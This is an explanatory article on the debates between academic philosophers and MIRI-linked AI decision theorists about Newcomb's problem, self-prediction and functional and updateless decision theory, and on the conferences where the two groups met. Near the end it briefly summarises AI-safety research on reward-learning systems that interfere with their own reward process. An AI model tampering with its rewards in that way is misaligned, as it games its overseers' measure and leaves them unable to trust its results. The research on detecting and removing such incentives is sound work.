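# Meetings and online debates between academic philosophers and AI decision theorists

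## The two groups and the problem they share

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The usual advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Since the 1970s philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities to use in that sum. The disagreement matters most when somebody has predicted the agent's choice. Since the early 2010s two groups with quite different backgrounds, academic philosophers and AI decision theorists, have argued about such cases at conferences, in papers and on internet forums.

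Academic decision theorists are mostly university philosophers who publish in refereed journals. Most of those who draw the distinction discussed here favour causal decision theory (CDT), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes as the prevailing form. The other group formed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the public forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, started LessWrong in February 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*.

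The MIRI circle came to the subject through the design of artificial agents. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reasoned that tests cannot cover every situation a smarter-than-human system will meet, so its builders need a theory of why its decisions will be good. They wanted a formal statement of what the best decision is, even if no computer could run it. Software is also more likely than people to face predictors. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code, while humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves.

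### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's twin

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that both groups start from, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

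Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news. To learn that one had taken a single box would be very good news, because 99% of the people who do so find the million:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

CDT counts only the effects of the act, and the act cannot change a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty. Call the probability that the million is there p. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, because p is the same for both acts. EDT disagrees with CDT even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%.

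One-boxers point out that they leave rich. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended CDT in 1978, replied that if a predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Some causal decision theorists grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, but hold that the act of one-boxing is still irrational. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the charge that the game is rigged. They argued that a problem is unfair if it punishes agents for how they reach a decision, and that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which decision they reach.

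The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins know that they reason alike. A follower of CDT defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. A follower of EDT cooperates because her cooperation is strong evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

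### The formulas

Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's alternative to both. An FDT agent chooses as if settling the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models that procedure. In their notation, the three theories assign these values to an act *a*:

| Theory | Expected value of act *a* |
|---|---|
| EDT | E[V ∣ Act = *a*, Obs = *x*] |
| CDT | E[V ∣ do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*] |
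| FDT | E[V ∣ do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)] |

In each case the agent takes the act with the highest value. V is how good the outcome is for the agent, and E is the average of V weighted by P, the agent's probabilities. The vertical bar means "given". The variable Act is what the agent physically does, and Obs is what it has observed, here *x*. G is a graph of what depends on what.

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applying do(Act = *a*) means setting the act to *a* in the model, cutting its links to its usual causes, and recomputing only what the act causally affects. In Newcomb's problem the act doesn't affect the prediction, so the prediction stays fixed and CDT favours taking both boxes. EDT has no "do" operator. The agent conditions on the act as on any other evidence, which preserves every correlation.

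The FDT formula also uses Pearl's operator but applies it to a different variable, FDT(P, G, *x*), which stands for the output of the decision procedure when it runs on beliefs P, graph G and observation *x*. The agent's act depends on this output, and so does the prediction if the predictor worked by modelling the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence and compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must agree on 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other. Setting the output to "one box" therefore changes the prediction too, and the expected payoffs are again $990,000 against $11,000. FDT leads to cooperation in the twin's dilemma for the same reason.

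FDT differs from EDT when an action is correlated with an outcome that the agent's decision procedure does not affect. Suppose an honest predictor learns whether an agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is clean and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that the house is clean, so under EDT she pays. Under CDT and FDT she refuses, because neither her action nor her decision procedure affects whether the house has termites.

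FDT faces a problem that CDT does not. If a procedure returns "one box" on a given input, it is mathematically impossible for it to return "two boxes" on that input. FDT must still ask what would follow if it did, which means reasoning about a counterpossible, a supposition that something mathematically impossible is true. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. Pearl worked out how to recover a causal graph from observation and experiment, but there is no comparable method for the wider graph that FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues say that we cannot yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know.

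### Transparent boxes and the choice of a policy

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box on seeing the money there. If the agent sees the $1,000,000, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, because the agent's choice gives no further evidence about contents it can already see.

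Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong, handles this differently. A UDT agent compares policies, that is, rules that say what to do in each situation it might face, where CDT and EDT compare single acts. It also judges the policies by the probabilities it held before it looked. Consider two of them:

- Leave the $1,000 if the million is there, and take it if the million is missing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
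- Take everything in sight: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The first policy is far better, so the agent follows it and gives up $1,000 that it could certainly have had. Followers of CDT and EDT would also sign a binding promise to do this if someone offered it in time, and a UDT agent behaves as though it had signed. MacDermott and colleagues stress that both changes are necessary, because an agent that compares policies but already assumes the box is full will still take both boxes.

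McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the theory's rule as EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E). Here f is a policy, a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and E is a possible history of the world. M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f, U(E) is the history's value, and the sum runs over all possible histories. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility before any input arrives, then looks up the output that policy assigns to the input it receives.

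The predictor's decision to fill the box must depend on what it predicts the agent would do on seeing the box full. If it depended on a prediction of one-boxing in general, an agent could resolve to take one box only when the million was missing, and every prediction about that agent would be false.

MacDermott and colleagues compared the theories, including updateless versions of CDT and EDT, on all three problems:

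| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The row for updateless CDT shows that choosing a policy in advance is enough to win the million but not to secure cooperation with the twin, whose choice is not a causal effect of the agent's policy. For that, the agent needs evidential reasoning or FDT's logical dependence. Updateless EDT matches FDT in every column without appealing to counterpossibles, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute. This is awkward for FDT because its most distinctive part is also its least understood.

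Many philosophers stop accepting the argument for one-boxing when the boxes are transparent. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) held that the rational choice in that case is to take both boxes, since doing so guarantees the agent $1,000 more.

### From Nozick to FDT

The academic dispute took shape within about a decade of Nozick's paper. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability that the state would hold if one performed the act. Gibbard and Harper developed the idea in print in 1978 and distinguished causal from evidential decision theory. Brian Skyrms and Lewis soon produced versions of CDT that did not use such conditionals. EDT's defenders have included Ellery Eells in the 1980s and, more recently, Arif Ahmed.

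The LessWrong work began in 2009. That March Vladimir Nesov posted counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but after heads, paying seems only to lose $100. On 13 August Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, set out what became UDT and used this problem as his first example. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code, and to treat the physical universe as a program that calls the algorithm as a subroutine.

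Yudkowsky had discussed a theory of his own for some time before he set it out in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a manuscript of more than a hundred pages. In timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of an abstract computation that others may also be running. Much of Yudkowsky's case for TDT rests on what he called reflective consistency. A CDT agent that expected to face Newcomb's problem and could rewrite its own code would rewrite itself to take one box, and Yudkowsky thought this counted against CDT. TDT agents still update their probabilities on observations in the ordinary way, so they refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. FDT replaced TDT in 2017.

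### Why contact was slow

For years, academics who wanted to assess this work had few academic papers to evaluate. The ideas appeared in forum posts, comment threads and institute reports, which philosophers had no professional reason to read. Dai wrote his post partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, and one commenter asked how anyone was supposed to make sense of all the references to TDT in the meantime.

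Vocabulary was a further obstacle. Dai explained his theory with snippets of Python, while philosophers wrote about propositions, states and conditionals. The AI researchers also didn't always agree on what their own labels meant, which could make it hard for an outsider to know what to object to. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted a chat, the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, between MIRI researchers and two philosophers then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead. Carlsmith had taken FDT to be roughly updateless CDT. Abram Demski of MIRI told him that FDT might or might not be updateless, and Bensinger partly disagreed with Demski. Bensinger guessed that a philosopher might see two decision theories where his colleagues would see about eight, and he explained that the 2017 paper presents FDT as a single theory because its intended readers were mainstream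 philosophers.

The two groups also had different aims. Philosophers mostly wanted to know which act is rational for a person in a given situation, while Dai and Yudkowsky wanted to know what to write into a machine. It is disputed whether these are separate questions. When MacAskill (2019) brought an academic's objections to LessWrong in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he noted that many in that community took FDT very seriously, but that academic decision theorists still did not and had said little about it publicly.

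The surviving records of the exchanges are uneven. Conference programmes and participant lists show who attended, but not whether anyone changed their mind. Co-written papers are better evidence of agreement, at least on the claims their authors were willing to sign. Schwarz made a referee report public, which is rare, and MacAskill's post has a long comment thread, although he warned in the post that he would probably not have time to join in. Surveys and citation counts cover many more people but provide little information about their reasons. Private conversations can be recorded only in a brief parenthesis. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a personal conversation in 2015 with James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, for his view that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

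## The Cambridge conference of 2015 and the series that followed

From 13 to 19 May 2015, with the Sunday off, philosophers, computer scientists and MIRI researchers met at Newnham College, Cambridge, for a conference called "Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence". Two Cambridge philosophers, Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, led the organising for the university's philosophy department, MIRI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. Ahmed's announcement of the event, *Self Prediction in Decision Theory and AI*, lists MIRI as the funder, with extra money for graduate bursaries from the Analysis Trust and the Mind Association. Registration was free and open to anyone until places ran out.

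MIRI (2015) listed twenty speakers. Thirteen were philosophers, among them the causal decision theorist James Joyce, Alan Hájek, Wlodek Rabinowicz, Jenann Ismael and Katie Steele. Joseph Halpern and Stuart Russell were academic computer scientists. The other five were the MIRI researchers Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire; Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, a MIRI research associate; and Vladimir Slepnev of Google, who had attended a MIRI workshop.

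CSER's page *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence* describes the theme as the special problems of agents whose confidence about how they will choose affects their choice. Philosophers had been arguing about these problems since the 1970s. MIRI helped pay to bring the speakers together.

### Can a deliberating agent predict her own choice?

Suppose a diner is deciding between red and white wine. A friend who knows her habits may think it 70% likely that she will order the red. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it makes no sense for the diner to assign such a probability herself while she is still deciding, and Isaac Levi later summarized the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi's restriction covers only the diner's own predictions about the choice she is now making, so he had no objection to the friend's forecast or to the diner's forecast of what she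 will order next week.

Rabinowicz distinguished two versions of the view in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). On the weak thesis, an agent gives none of her current options a probability of zero or one. On the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. Most of the dispute is about the strong thesis. Ahmed, Joyce, Rabinowicz and Hájek all reject it or think the case for it is weak, and all four spoke at Cambridge in 2015. Spohn and Levi did not speak there, but Price had defended the strong thesis in print.

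The strong thesis matters for Newcomb's problem because it spreads beyond the act itself. Rabinowicz showed that if an event E is more likely given an act A than without it, then the probability of A follows from the probability of E:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E ∣ not-A)] / [P(E ∣ A) − P(E ∣ not-A)]

Suppose A is one-boxing, E is the presence of the million, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent who is 70% confident that the million is there must then assign a probability of (0.70 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01), or about 70%, to taking one box. If she is not allowed to assign a probability to her choice, she is not allowed to assign one to the contents of the box either.

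A CDT agent doesn't need that probability in Newcomb's problem, because she takes both boxes whatever she thinks the opaque one holds. But in other problems her best act depends on what the predictor has done, and Hájek argued in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that CDT then needs probabilities for acts. EDT uses only the probabilities of outcomes given acts. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its classic form, defined these as ratios with the act's probability in the denominator, but both Rabinowicz and Hájek point out that one can treat them as basic instead. A sound argument against act probabilities would therefore count more against CDT than against EDT restated this way.

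### Bets on one's own choice

The best-known argument for the strong thesis is based on betting. Many philosophers measure a person's probability for an event by the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. If her price is $7 for a bet that pays $10, her probability is 0.7. Spohn argued that this method fails when the bet is on her own act.

Rabinowicz reconstructed the argument with numbers. In his version, an agent prefers B to A, and only an extra gain of more than $4 would make A the better choice. Someone then offers her a bet on A. The first two rows of the table are his examples, and the other two extend them.

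| Bet on A | Price ÷ prize | Net gain if she does A | A with the bet, compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to win $15 | 0.67 | $5 | $1 better |
| $4 to win $6 | 0.67 | $2 | $2 worse |
| $1 to win $6 | 0.17 | $5 | $1 better |
| $95 to win $100 | 0.95 | $5 | $1 better |

The agent who bets on her own act accepts the first bet and refuses the second, although the odds are the same. She also accepts the last two, whose odds are very different. Somebody who thought rain 70% likely and was offered the same bets on rain would take the first two, which would gain him 50 cents and 20 cents on average, and refuse the last, which would lose him $25 on average. He takes the odds into account, while she considers only the net gain. Her behaviour therefore gives no betting rate for A, and if probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability for A.

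Rabinowicz replied that this reasoning assumes she is certain to do A once she has bet on it, whereas she might buy the bet and still doubt that she will follow through. He then repaired the argument so that it no longer needs that assumption. An attractive bet gives her a new motive to do A, so the offer raises the probability of A, and the bet cannot measure what that probability was before the offer. Rabinowicz accepted this much and concluded that probabilities and betting rates can differ, and that the agent may still have a probability that bets fail to reveal.

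Rabinowicz even described an arrangement that would, in principle, reveal an agent's probability for doing A. She promises to take one side of a bet on A at a fixed price, before she knows whether the other party will make her buy or sell. Suppose the bet pays $10 if she does A, and her probability for A is 0.6. At a price of $6, neither side gains or loses on average. At $5, buying gains $1 on average and selling loses $1, so an agent who judges the deal by its worse side refuses. She therefore accepts only the price that matches her probability. Because she doesn't know which side she will take, the promise gives her no new motive to do A. Rabinowicz admitted that agents are rarely so completely uncertain about which side they will take.

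Levi's own argument is different. It concerns an agent who prefers *a* to *b* and is offered a bet that pays $10 if she does *a*. Levi treated the bet as part of the same decision, so her options include combinations such as "do *a* and buy the bet". Even if the bet costs $10, she gets the money back by doing *a*, so this combination is as good for her as simply doing *a* and better than doing *b*. Her betting rate for *a* is therefore 1. If that is also her probability, she is certain that she will do *a*. Levi held that an act she is certain not to perform is not an option for her, which excludes *b*. Only options that a theory of rational choice would approve remain, so the theory has nothing to rule out. Levi thought it better to give up the agent's probabilities for her own acts.

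Rabinowicz answered with the case of a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who would be glad to swerve into the next lane and accelerate. If he has any doubt about whether he will swerve, he may not be willing to accelerate. Similarly, an agent may be happy to do *a* and buy the bet at full price, yet be wary of buying the bet alone. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that the agent controls both parts of the combination, which leaves no room for such doubts, and that if she can consider the bet on its own, she is no longer deliberating about the act.

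In the same paper Levi made his claim narrower than his critics had supposed. He thought a deliberating agent could coherently have probabilities for her options, but that they were useless because she could not use them to work out expected values. Spohn had similarly argued that an agent picks the act she likes most, however probable it is. The remaining dispute was over whether act probabilities serve any purpose.

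### Hájek's reply

Hájek's paper is the fullest attack on the strong thesis, and in it he thanks the audience of the 2015 conference. He renamed the thesis DARC, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". Reflexive credences are degrees of belief about oneself.

He sided with Rabinowicz on betting and gave an example of a bet that changes the confidence it is meant to measure. He was highly confident that he would fall asleep that night. If somebody offered him a million dollars for falling asleep, his confidence would collapse, because he would lie awake worrying about the money. Nobody would infer that he had no degree of belief before the offer.

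He argued against Levi that a rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about her own rationality is never that good. Even if she were certain, she might need time to find out which option is best, and until then she can't rule out choosing a worse one. He also thought Levi had confused being sure one won't do something with being unable to do it, since a diner who has settled on red wine could still order white.

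Price had argued that an agent has no evidence about her choice from her own point of view. Hájek thought Price had this backwards. The agent knows how she chose in the past, as onlookers do, and she can also feel a slight leaning one way that nobody else can detect. Because she has better evidence than the onlookers, she has more reason than they do to assign a probability to her choice.

Several of Hájek's objections concern the gaps that the DARC thesis leaves in a person's beliefs. Suppose a diner thinks in the morning that she is 50% likely to order red wine that evening. On the thesis, this probability vanishes when she begins to deliberate and a new one appears when she has decided, though standard Bayesian theory lets probabilities change only in response to evidence. The gaps also spread to beliefs about other people. If Hájek believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes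 to Iraq, he can have no probability for her worrying while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy. If he has a twin who will choose as he does, he can have no probability for the twin's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares's twins are in this situation, so the thesis would leave each twin without any estimate of what the other will do.

Hájek replied to Spohn's charge that act probabilities are useless by citing theories that use them. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent starts with a probability for each option and uses these probabilities to calculate the options' expected utilities. She raises the probability of any option with a higher expected utility than her present state of indecision, then calculates again. By the moment of decision, the option she chooses has a probability of almost 1. In this model, deliberation consists mostly of shifts in the agent's act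 probabilities. Frank Arntzenius used a similar model to defend CDT against apparent counterexamples.

A footnote in Hájek's paper records part of an exchange at the conference. In a talk called "What Ramsey Got Right", Price suggested that a deliberating agent may have probabilities for her acts after all, but that these are "muted" and don't guide her decision. Hájek compares this to pressing a clutch, an image he credits to John Cusbert. Hájek doubted that a muted belief is still a belief if beliefs are defined by what they do. He also welcomed the suggestion as a retreat from the DARC thesis. The footnote is direct evidence that Price was offering a weaker claim in Cambridge than he had defended in print, though it doesn't show what led him to it.

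Hájek's examples are mostly easy choices such as wine and dinner. In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply published alongside his paper, Vavova objected that the trouble appears only with hard ones. She borrowed a case from Berislav Marušić, in which a man who has kept 30% of his past exercise resolutions is thinking about running a marathon. If he believes that he will train properly, he believes against the evidence. If he believes he will probably give up, it is hard to see how he can sincerely resolve to run. Suppose instead that he would certainly train, but gets a place only if he wins a lottery with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but in Vavova's view the runner should not treat them alike, because whether he trains is up to him. She concluded that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. The runner may use his record to plan,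 for example by finding a training partner, but he would be wrong to regard giving up as he would losing the lottery.

### What Liu and Price kept of the thesis

Price returned to the question with Yang Liu, a philosopher at Cambridge. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) conceded that the thesis is trivially false if its terms are read broadly enough, and looked for a reading on which it is both true and interesting.

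Liu and Price began with Hájek's complaint about gaps, periods when a person has no definite level of confidence in something. Suppose a detective, Miss Marple, was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, learned something important at lunch, and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, and there is no new figure yet. Anyone who takes time to absorb evidence has such gaps, and Liu and Price saw nothing alarming in them. If deliberation is a way of updating one's beliefs about what one will do, it should produce gaps too.

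This weakens Hájek's objection but gives the thesis little support, since an agent who thought fast enough would have no gap. For stronger support, Liu and Price turned to the philosopher Richard Moran's account of "transparency". If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory, but if they ask whether you believe it is raining now, you look out of the window, treating the question about your belief as a question about the weather. Moran held that, similarly, a person who asks himself what he is about to do normally answers by considering what there is most reason to do.

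Their example is a guest at a bed and breakfast. The landlady asks whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast today. Once he starts deliberating about the first question, he can only hear the second as the same question. He could consult a digital assistant that predicts his orders from past behaviour. But the assistant has no responsibility for the decision, so Liu and Price did not count its forecast as his own belief. On their reading, deliberation excludes beliefs about one's own act that are based on evidence in the way an observer's are. An agent may still know what she will do because she has decided, or tentatively decided, to do it.

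Liu and Price applied this to Joyce, who had defended act probabilities against Levi, in a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019). Joyce treats an intention partly as a belief that makes itself true. As the agent comes to see A as the better option, she becomes more confident that she will decide on A, and that confidence is evidence that she will. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the betting approach in the 1920s, would not have counted her intention as a belief. Liu and Price thought this difference was mostly about words. Joyce agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A", and that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

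The reconciliation makes the thesis less useful as an argument against CDT. Liu and Price accept that in a deliberation with several steps, the agent can form a probability for her act after each provisional intention, which appears to be all that Joyce's and Skyrms's models require. The remaining thesis limits where an agent's probabilities for her own acts may come from, but it does not rule out stepwise versions of CDT.

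Philosophers have continued to debate the rest. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) allows some use of predictions about oneself in deliberation, but defends a constraint on their role. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) models an agent whose choice probabilities shift as she deliberates. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) defends a position closer to Price's. It holds that people are entitled by default to rely on their own agency, and can move directly from reasons for an act to a view of the future in which they perform it.

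### The talks from MIRI's side

MIRI counted at least six talks at the conference that dealt directly with its own research agenda. One was a public lecture by Russell on the long-term future of AI. The other five came from the speakers with ties to the institute:

- Soares, "What is a what if?", on theories of counterfactuals for AI.
- Slepnev, "Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals".
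- LaVictoire, "Decision theory and the logic of provability", on programs that can cooperate by proving things about each other.
- Fallenstein, "Vingean reflection", on how an agent can reason about a successor too clever for it to predict in detail.
- Armstrong, "Anthropic decision theory", on choice when an agent may be one of several copies.

The talks by Soares and Slepnev came closest to the philosophers' question. A deterministic program that can read its own code might prove, before it acts, that it will choose A. In ordinary logic, every statement that begins "if I choose B" is then true, because its first half is false. The program could "prove" that B would bring ruin or that it would bring riches, and neither proof would help it choose. The designer of an agent that reasons by proof therefore has a reason to keep it from becoming certain of its act too early, which recalls the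 weak thesis. But this reason comes from logic, not from the arguments about betting rates, and it leads to the problem of counterpossibles, which a diner choosing between wines doesn't face.

The other three subjects were less closely related to the DARC thesis. A successor's choice is someone else's, or at most one's own future choice, and Levi did not object to predicting either. Programs that read each other's code face the same prediction problem as players in a game. Armstrong's subject, however, is related to one of Hájek's examples, in which a person knows all about two agents' decisions but not which agent she is. Under the DARC thesis, she could assign no probability to either agent's choice, since one of the choices is hers.

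The published papers contain little sign that these lines of thought influenced each other. Hájek thanks twenty-two people by name for discussion, including none of the five speakers linked to MIRI. He also thanks the conference audience, so one of the five may have made a useful remark. His paper and Liu and Price's two papers cite no work from MIRI. Liu and Price thank audiences at Cambridge and elsewhere, but do not mention the 2015 conference. Acknowledgements are good evidence that an author presented the work to certain people, but they rarely show which comments changed it and cannot show what the audience learned.

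### From self-prediction to the future of AI

A smaller workshop on AI, decision theory and severe uncertainty took place at Trinity College, Cambridge, on 17 March. CSER's notice omits the year, but it must be between 2016 and 2019, because one speaker, Catrin Campbell-Moore, had moved to Bristol since the 2015 conference, and Price and Liu presented "Heart of DARCness", which appeared in 2019. The other speakers were Ahmed, Richard Bradley and Bernhard Salow. CSER and the university's School of Arts and Humanities paid for the workshop, and nobody from MIRI was on the programme.

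The series proper began in July 2017, also at Trinity College, under the title "Decision Theory and the Future of AI". Liu and Price organised it with Stephan Hartmann of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. Hartmann's centre hosted it with CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), another Cambridge centre for research on AI. In the programme, DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers stated a broader aim than in 2015. They proposed to use decision theory to help make the long-term development of AI beneficial, and to build a community for that work.

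Of the ten speakers, only Halpern and Reuben Stern had also spoken in 2015. Stern, Frederick Eberhardt and Jiji Zhang spoke about causation and causal models. Halpern, Thomas Icard and Pedro Ortega of Google DeepMind discussed agents with limited computing power or time to think. Ulrike Hahn examined several arguments that decision theory might have little relevance to the future of AI.

Two of the talks took up the disagreement between academics and MIRI more directly. R. A. Briggs asked how realistic the puzzles are that make decision theories disagree. Briggs mentioned a recent class of rivals to CDT and EDT, designed for more complicated puzzles, and argued that such cases are rare and can often be handled by describing the problem differently. If that is right, much of the dispute has little practical importance.

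Ramana Kumar, presenting joint work with Daniel Kokotajlo, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in "New Work for Decision Theorists". He distinguished the question of which norms govern reasoning about means and ends from the question of which decision procedures to install in AI systems, in institutions and, where possible, in ourselves. Kumar held that CDT and EDT are clearly bad answers to the second question, whatever their merits as answers to the first, and he suggested that some decision theorists may have been working on the second all along. The second question was very close to the one that had led Dai and Yudkowsky to take up decision theory, although MIRI had not organised the conference.

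The second meeting took place in Munich in July 2018. Its organisers planned to connect decision theory with quantum information theory, social network analysis and causal inference, according to CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* notice. The programme published by LCFI lists several talks on machine learning, including one by Tom Everitt on aligning the goals of reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, and one by Tina Eliassi-Rad on justice in machine learning. Spohn gave a talk on equilibria in games. Only one talk, by Johannes Treutlein of the Technical University of Berlin, mentions Newcomb's problem or its relatives in its title. He spoke on how the decision theory of such problems differs between humans and machines.

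The Australian National University in Canberra hosted the third meeting in 2019, and LCFI co-sponsored it. Attendance was by invitation. CSER's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence III* page lists nine speakers, including the computer scientists Tom Dietterich and Toby Walsh and the philosophers Johanna Thoma and Anna Mahtani. Joyce was the only speaker who had also spoken in 2015, although Hájek was now an organiser.

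Of the twenty speakers from 2015, only Halpern, Stern and Joyce gave talks again over the three meetings. None of the five with ties to MIRI did, and MIRI was no longer an organiser. Causal inference and machine learning largely replaced self-prediction as topics. The meetings still attracted AI researchers, but increasingly ones from universities and companies that worked on machine learning. The speaker lists don't show whether MIRI withdrew or whether Price and his colleagues wanted a wider field.

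### What the series left in print

A fourth meeting was due at Peking University in 2020, but the Covid pandemic prevented it. LMU Munich's *Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* page describes a joint project with Cambridge under the same name from 2020 to 2024. The series produced a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*. The organisers invited submissions by March 2018, according to PhilEvents' *Synthese Special Issue on Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* notice, and the issue appeared in 2021. Liu, Hartmann and Price (2022) also edited a book from the series.

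In *Decision Theory and the Future of AI*, Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) introduced the special issue's seven papers and explained that several had been presented at the conferences, while others had been submitted through the open call. Two have clear origins in the 2017 programme. Stern spoke and then wrote about what follows for causal reasoning and CDT if causes must come before their effects. Zhang, with Teddy Seidenfeld and Hailin Liu, developed his paper from a talk on how to interpret the probabilities in a causal network as an agent's own degrees of belief. The programme is useful evidence here because its abstracts can be compared with the finished papers, but the comparison shows only that each author kept working on the problem. Zhang and Stern would probably have written about causal models without any conference on AI.

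Kenny Easwaran, who had spoken in 2015, contributed a classification of Newcomb problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that links the act to the state of the world. He sorted decision theories by where in that structure the hypothetical intervention occurs, which for CDT is the act. He suggested that some theories point to a conflict between different relevant notions of rationality. On that view, a philosopher who assesses the act and a designer who assesses the procedure could both be right.

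Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Kumar and Victoria Krakovna used causal diagrams to study a problem in AI safety. It may be easier for a system that learns from rewards to interfere with the process that produces them than to do the task. They worked out when such a system has an incentive to interfere and described designs that remove that incentive. Everitt and Kumar had each spoken at one of the meetings, and Everitt later co-wrote the comparison of CDT, EDT and FDT with MacDermott and Belardinelli. Everitt's work is consistent with the organisers' hope of drawing machine-learning researchers towards decision theory, though it can't show that a talk in Munich led him there.

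Caspar Oesterheld's paper was the closest to MIRI's concerns. He asked which decision theory an AI system would actually follow if its goal were to get the highest score from an overseer. The system uses a decision theory to pursue a high score, and the overseer uses one to calculate the expected utility of the system's acts. Oesterheld worked out when each theory describes the system's behaviour.

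Newcomb's problem shows why the answer can vary. Suppose the overseer uses CDT's method to draw up a table of scores in advance, with a fixed probability that the million is there. Two-boxing then scores $1,000 more than one-boxing. A system that wants the higher score takes both boxes, even if it reasons by EDT, because the scores are already in the table. If the overseer instead opens the boxes the system has taken and awards a score equal to the money inside, EDT and CDT systems choose differently, as they do in the original problem. A designer who chose EDT for the system could therefore still get a two-boxer because of how the overseer assigns scores.

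## MIRI's workshops and the philosophers who attended

MIRI's researchers outnumbered philosophers at MIRI's own workshops, whereas philosophers had heavily outnumbered them at Cambridge in 2015. MIRI's *Research Workshops* page lists 27 workshops between November 2012 and July 2018, all but one in Berkeley. Most had eight to thirteen participants, who usually spent between a weekend and a week working on open problems.

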